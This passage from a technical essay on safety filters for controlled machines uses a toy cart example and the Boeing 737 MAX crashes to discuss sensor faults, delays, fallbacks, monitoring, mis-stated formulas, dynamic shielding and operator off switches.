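| fixed margin for typical uncertainty | 0.15% | 29% | 0.53 m |
| fixed margin for the largest uncertainty | 0% | 49% | 1.14 m |
| margin that follows the uncertainty | 0% | 29% | 0.70 m |

The last filter, Paudel and Borquez's own, includes the estimate and its uncertainty in the state and treats surprising measurements as moves by an opponent. It intervened far less than the filter with the largest margin. Its advantage over the filter with the typical margin is less clear, since that filter intervened equally often and collided in only three runs.

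Fixed margins did worse in a second simulation, where a pursuer tried to cause a collision. Even the largest margin failed in 4.1% to 7.2% of runs, depending on the initial uncertainty, compared with 0.1% to 2.5% for the new filter. But the new filter intervened in at least 91% of runs.

Its guarantee is also weaker than that of a filter with exact readings. With the settings used for the car, the probability of being clear of the obstacle is at least 98.9% at any given moment, not over the whole run. If the errors at 100 moments were independent, the bound for all 100 would be only 33%. Paudel and Borquez acknowledge that they don't prove anything about whole runs. They also assume that the estimator's uncertainty estimates are correct, but a miscalibrated sensor can make them wrong.

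### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when the condition on sensing fails. In both, an automated system called MCAS acted on false sensor data and worked against the pilots. MCAS was not formally verified in the sense used here, so the crashes don't contradict any of the theorems.

MCAS could tilt the aircraft's nose down during manual flight by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It did so when either of two sensors gave too high a reading for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) describes both accidents.

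On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for 10 seconds. The pilots moved it back with the trim switches on their control wheels, and about 5 seconds later MCAS moved it nose-down again. The pilots then briefly extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew didn't fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensors differed by 59 degrees, and 157 people died.

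A proof that MCAS always lowered the nose when the angle of attack was too high would not have helped, because the angle wasn't too high. The cart can fail in the same way. Suppose it starts at 0.5 with its sensor stuck at 9.0. At 9.0 the filter allows only full reverse, so it replaces every operator command with −0.1. In still air, the cart backs off the start of the track on the sixth step.

The US regulator, the FAA (2020), reviewed Boeing's changes to the system before letting the aircraft fly again:

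- MCAS now uses both sensors, and the software guards against activation by a faulty one.
- It activates only once each time the sensors report a high angle.
- It stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough control over the aircraft's pitch.

Comparing two sensors shows when they disagree, but not which one is right, and it misses a fault that affects both equally. The limits on how often and how far MCAS can act still help when both sensors share a fault.

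Such limits on a guiding controller protect a correct operator from a faulty filter but weaken the filter's protection against a mistaken operator. If the filter may change a command by at most 0.3, it can only reduce the operator's command of 0.7 at x = 8.7 to 0.4, and the cart leaves the track even in still air.

### Late readings and slow updates

Jiang and colleagues run the guiding controller on the car, so delays in the link to the operator don't affect the guarantee. A steering command that arrives a second late is still checked against the car's current state, like any other command. The delay may still make the operator steer worse, in which case the filter has to intervene more often.

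A delay in the car's own sensing is different because the filter checks the command against a state the car has already left. Suppose the cart has just moved from 8.0 to 8.7, but the reading is one step old. The filter still uses 8.0 and allows commands up to 0.9, which could take the cart to 9.6 even without a gust. If the filter accounts for the delay and stores the last command, 0.7, it can calculate that the cart is between 8.6 and 8.8 and limit the next command to 0.1. Each further step of delay adds 0.1 to the uncertainty in both directions.

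The time between updates also matters, because proofs in continuous time don't automatically cover a controller that updates at intervals, as *Physical AI* notes. Suppose a barrier condition limits a robot's speed towards a wall to 6 times its distance per second. At 10 centimetres, it may move at 0.6 metres per second. If the controller adjusted the speed continuously, the robot would slow down and never hit the wall. If it updated only every 0.2 seconds, the robot would hit the wall, because at that speed it would travel 12 centimetres between updates. Computing the allowed commands for a whole interval, as with the cart's backward reachable sets, avoids this error.

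Some filters approximate the correction because computing it exactly takes too long or needs too much information. *Local Safety Filters for Networked Systems via Two-Time-Scale Design* (2026) describes a network filter that follows the exact correction with a short lag. The filter doesn't guarantee safety in general, but the paper bounds how far the system can stray from the path it would take under the exact correction. A designer could add this maximum distance to the safety margin. Without noise, the distance shrinks toward zero as the filter gets faster, but estimation errors keep it above zero.

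Checking every command can also take a lot of computing time. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) found that a shield multiplied the computing time of their simulations by 31 to 40, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. To reduce this, they identified beforehand where the neural network steering the robot always acts safely, and ran the shield only elsewhere. Nobody can analyse a human operator that way, but a guiding controller can skip the check wherever every command is safe. For the rule that the cart must stay on the track, it can skip the check anywhere from 0.2 to 7.9.

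### When the solver finds nothing

A filter that solves an optimisation problem at every step sometimes finds no solution, even if the machine could still avoid the danger. Paudel and Borquez also tested a barrier filter on their simulated car, and its solver found no solution in 13% of time steps. This happened when the car was heading straight for the centre of the obstacle. On that heading, turning slightly left or right does not immediately change the distance to the obstacle, so no steering command satisfied the filter's condition.

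The controller then needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the solver. The backup sequence that Park and colleagues store can work, but it can't respond to gusts. Even a fallback as simple as full reverse can gain time. From x = 8.7, it keeps the cart on the track for at least 43 steps without any position reading. If a step takes 0.2 seconds, the sensor or the solver has more than eight seconds to recover.

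Stopping is the usual fallback for a vehicle, but it isn't always safe. A vehicle on a level crossing, for example, should keep going. *Physical AI* points out that a legged robot may fall if it freezes in mid-stride, and that a robot may drop its load if its power is cut. A fallback therefore needs its own safety proof for the states in which it may have to take over. It also shouldn't depend on the part that has failed. If the filter and the fallback use the same stale position, switching between them achieves little.

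### Monitoring the assumptions

A monitor can check some of the conditions during the run. For the cart, it would compare each new position with the predicted x + u, and any difference above 0.1 would show that the bound on gusts is wrong. If this happens in the middle of the track, the controller can keep the cart further from the end, but if it happens at 8.9, the cart has already left the track by the time the monitor detects the error.

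The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the assumptions hold. Readings from a calm day don't show whether stronger gusts are possible. The monitor would also miss the sensor stuck at 9.0. After each command of −0.1, it predicts a reading of 8.9 and gets 9.0, the same difference a steady gust of 0.1 would cause. A second position sensor would expose the fault.

The 737 MAX had an alert for when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. According to the FAA, the alert was meant to be standard but worked only if the airline had also chosen an optional angle-of-attack display. Boeing later fixed this. Even a working alarm is useful only if the controller or the operator still has time to respond and knows what to do.

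### When the formula is wrong

The proof shows that the machine satisfies the formula, but it doesn't show that the formula matches what people want. In one parking formula, for example, Jiang and colleagues write the requirement to enter the lot as ◇□P, where P is the set of positions inside it, and state that this also prevents collisions with its walls. But ◇□P lets the car cross the boundary any finite number of times before it stays inside for good. Preventing collisions requires a □ clause that excludes the wall positions. Both drivers in the user study parked safely, so the mistake had no visible effect.

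A correct formula can still fail if the machine misjudges whether the formula's propositions are true. A robot might correctly apply the rule "never enter a region with a person in it" and still hit someone its camera didn't detect.

A rule can also be right nearly all the time but wrong at a critical moment. Suppose the end of the cart's track is only a painted line, with clear ground beyond it. The cart is at 8.7 in bay B when a lorry starts reversing into the bay from behind. The operator sees on the camera that the lorry will stop at about 9.2. A command of 1 would take the cart to at least 9.6, out of the lorry's way. But the filter has no information about the lorry and sends 0.2 instead. The cart gets no further than 9.0, and the lorry hits it.

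The filter worked as designed up to the collision. The model, the reading and the timing were all correct, and the cart was on the track and in its bay. The operator knew that breaking the rule was safer, but had no way to give the filter that information.

The designers could add a rule about lorries and rank it above the rule about the painted line. That works if they think of lorries beforehand and the cart can detect them. A wider safety margin would make this case worse, because it would keep the cart even further from the line.

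### Changing the rules during the run

A filter that can change its rules while the machine is running could handle more such cases. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, designed one for a robot that discovers obstacles as it drives. The robot sees a square area around itself, which the method divides into cells. The method works as follows:

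1. Before the run, it computes a separate shield for each cell, which keeps the robot out of that cell.
2. During the run, it selects the shields for the cells that contain obstacles and keeps only the commands that all of them allow.
3. It then removes commands that lead to a dead end, where the shields no longer have a command in common.

The last step catches conflicts like the one between the two lorries that stood end to end, where either could be avoided alone, but not both together. Computing a shield for every combination of obstacles instead would be infeasible, since even the coarsest grid has 400 cells and therefore 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations.

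Changing shields is risky because the new one may have no safe command from the robot's current position. The method therefore treats everything outside the robot's view as an obstacle. If the new shield can't take over, the old one stays in use and keeps the robot within the area it had already seen. The proof assumes obstacles don't move, so it doesn't cover people or reversing lorries.

Preparation took 3 to 19 minutes, depending on the grid. Updating the shield took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing it from scratch. But the simulated robot needed a new command every 0.1 seconds. A real robot could keep using the old shield until the new one was ready, though it would then explore more slowly. In some simulations, the robot got stuck.

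The method can only combine rules that somebody has listed in advance. The cart's designers could list the painted line as a separate rule that can be dropped when a lorry approaches, but they would have to decide who or what may drop it.

A new rule can also come too late for the controller to satisfy it. If the cart is at 8.7 and a new rule requires it to stay below 8.5, full reverse takes it to between 8.5 and 8.7, and a steady gust could hold it at 8.7 indefinitely. Recursive feasibility covers only the rules in force when the controller chose its earlier commands.

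### Switching the filter off

An off switch would have let the operator escape the lorry, but the rule is then guaranteed only until the operator uses the switch. If p means "the cart is on the track" and d means "the operator has switched the filter off", the rule □p becomes

□p ∨ (p U d)

When the operator switches the filter off, a safe command still exists, but the operator might not choose it. Any guarantee that the cart will eventually park also ends.

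If the switch is the remedy for a faulty filter, safety also depends on how quickly the operator notices the fault. With the sensor stuck at 9.0, the cart at 0.5 and each step taking 0.2 seconds, the operator has about a second to react. When certifying the 737 MAX, Boeing followed guidance that assumed pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

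Part of the problem was that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' responses reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor fault behind it, according to the NTSB. That fault also set off a stall warning and several other alerts, so the real crews had much more to deal with than the pilots in the tests. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) reported that the Lion Air pilots had also never received instructions on how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction.

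The aircraft had switches that cut off MCAS. On the flight before the Lion Air accident, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used them, but by then the stabiliser was already pushing the nose down. The switches disconnected the pilots' own electric trim as well as MCAS, so the crew had to keep pulling on the control column. The flight recorder shows brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before the crash, which suggests the switches were back on. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS moved the stabiliser down again.

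An off switch for the filter should leave operators every control they need to recover, and the filter shouldn't be able to put the machine in a state they can't recover from. The FAA now requires that, after a foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a special procedure.

Operators could suspend some rules and keep others. For example, a button on the cart could suspend the rule about the painted line but not the rules about obstacles. The remaining rules would keep their guarantee if the controller had sets computed for them in advance. The dispute over final authority includes who should be allowed to press such a button.

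Switching the filter back on can be a problem too. Suppose the cart has escaped the lorry and stands at 9.7. The rule "always on the track" is already broken, so no command can satisfy it. In still air, the operator can reverse to 9.0 in seven steps, but a steady gust could prevent the cart from getting back. The filter needs a new task before it can resume, and the guarantee starts again only once the cart is in a state from which that task is achievable.
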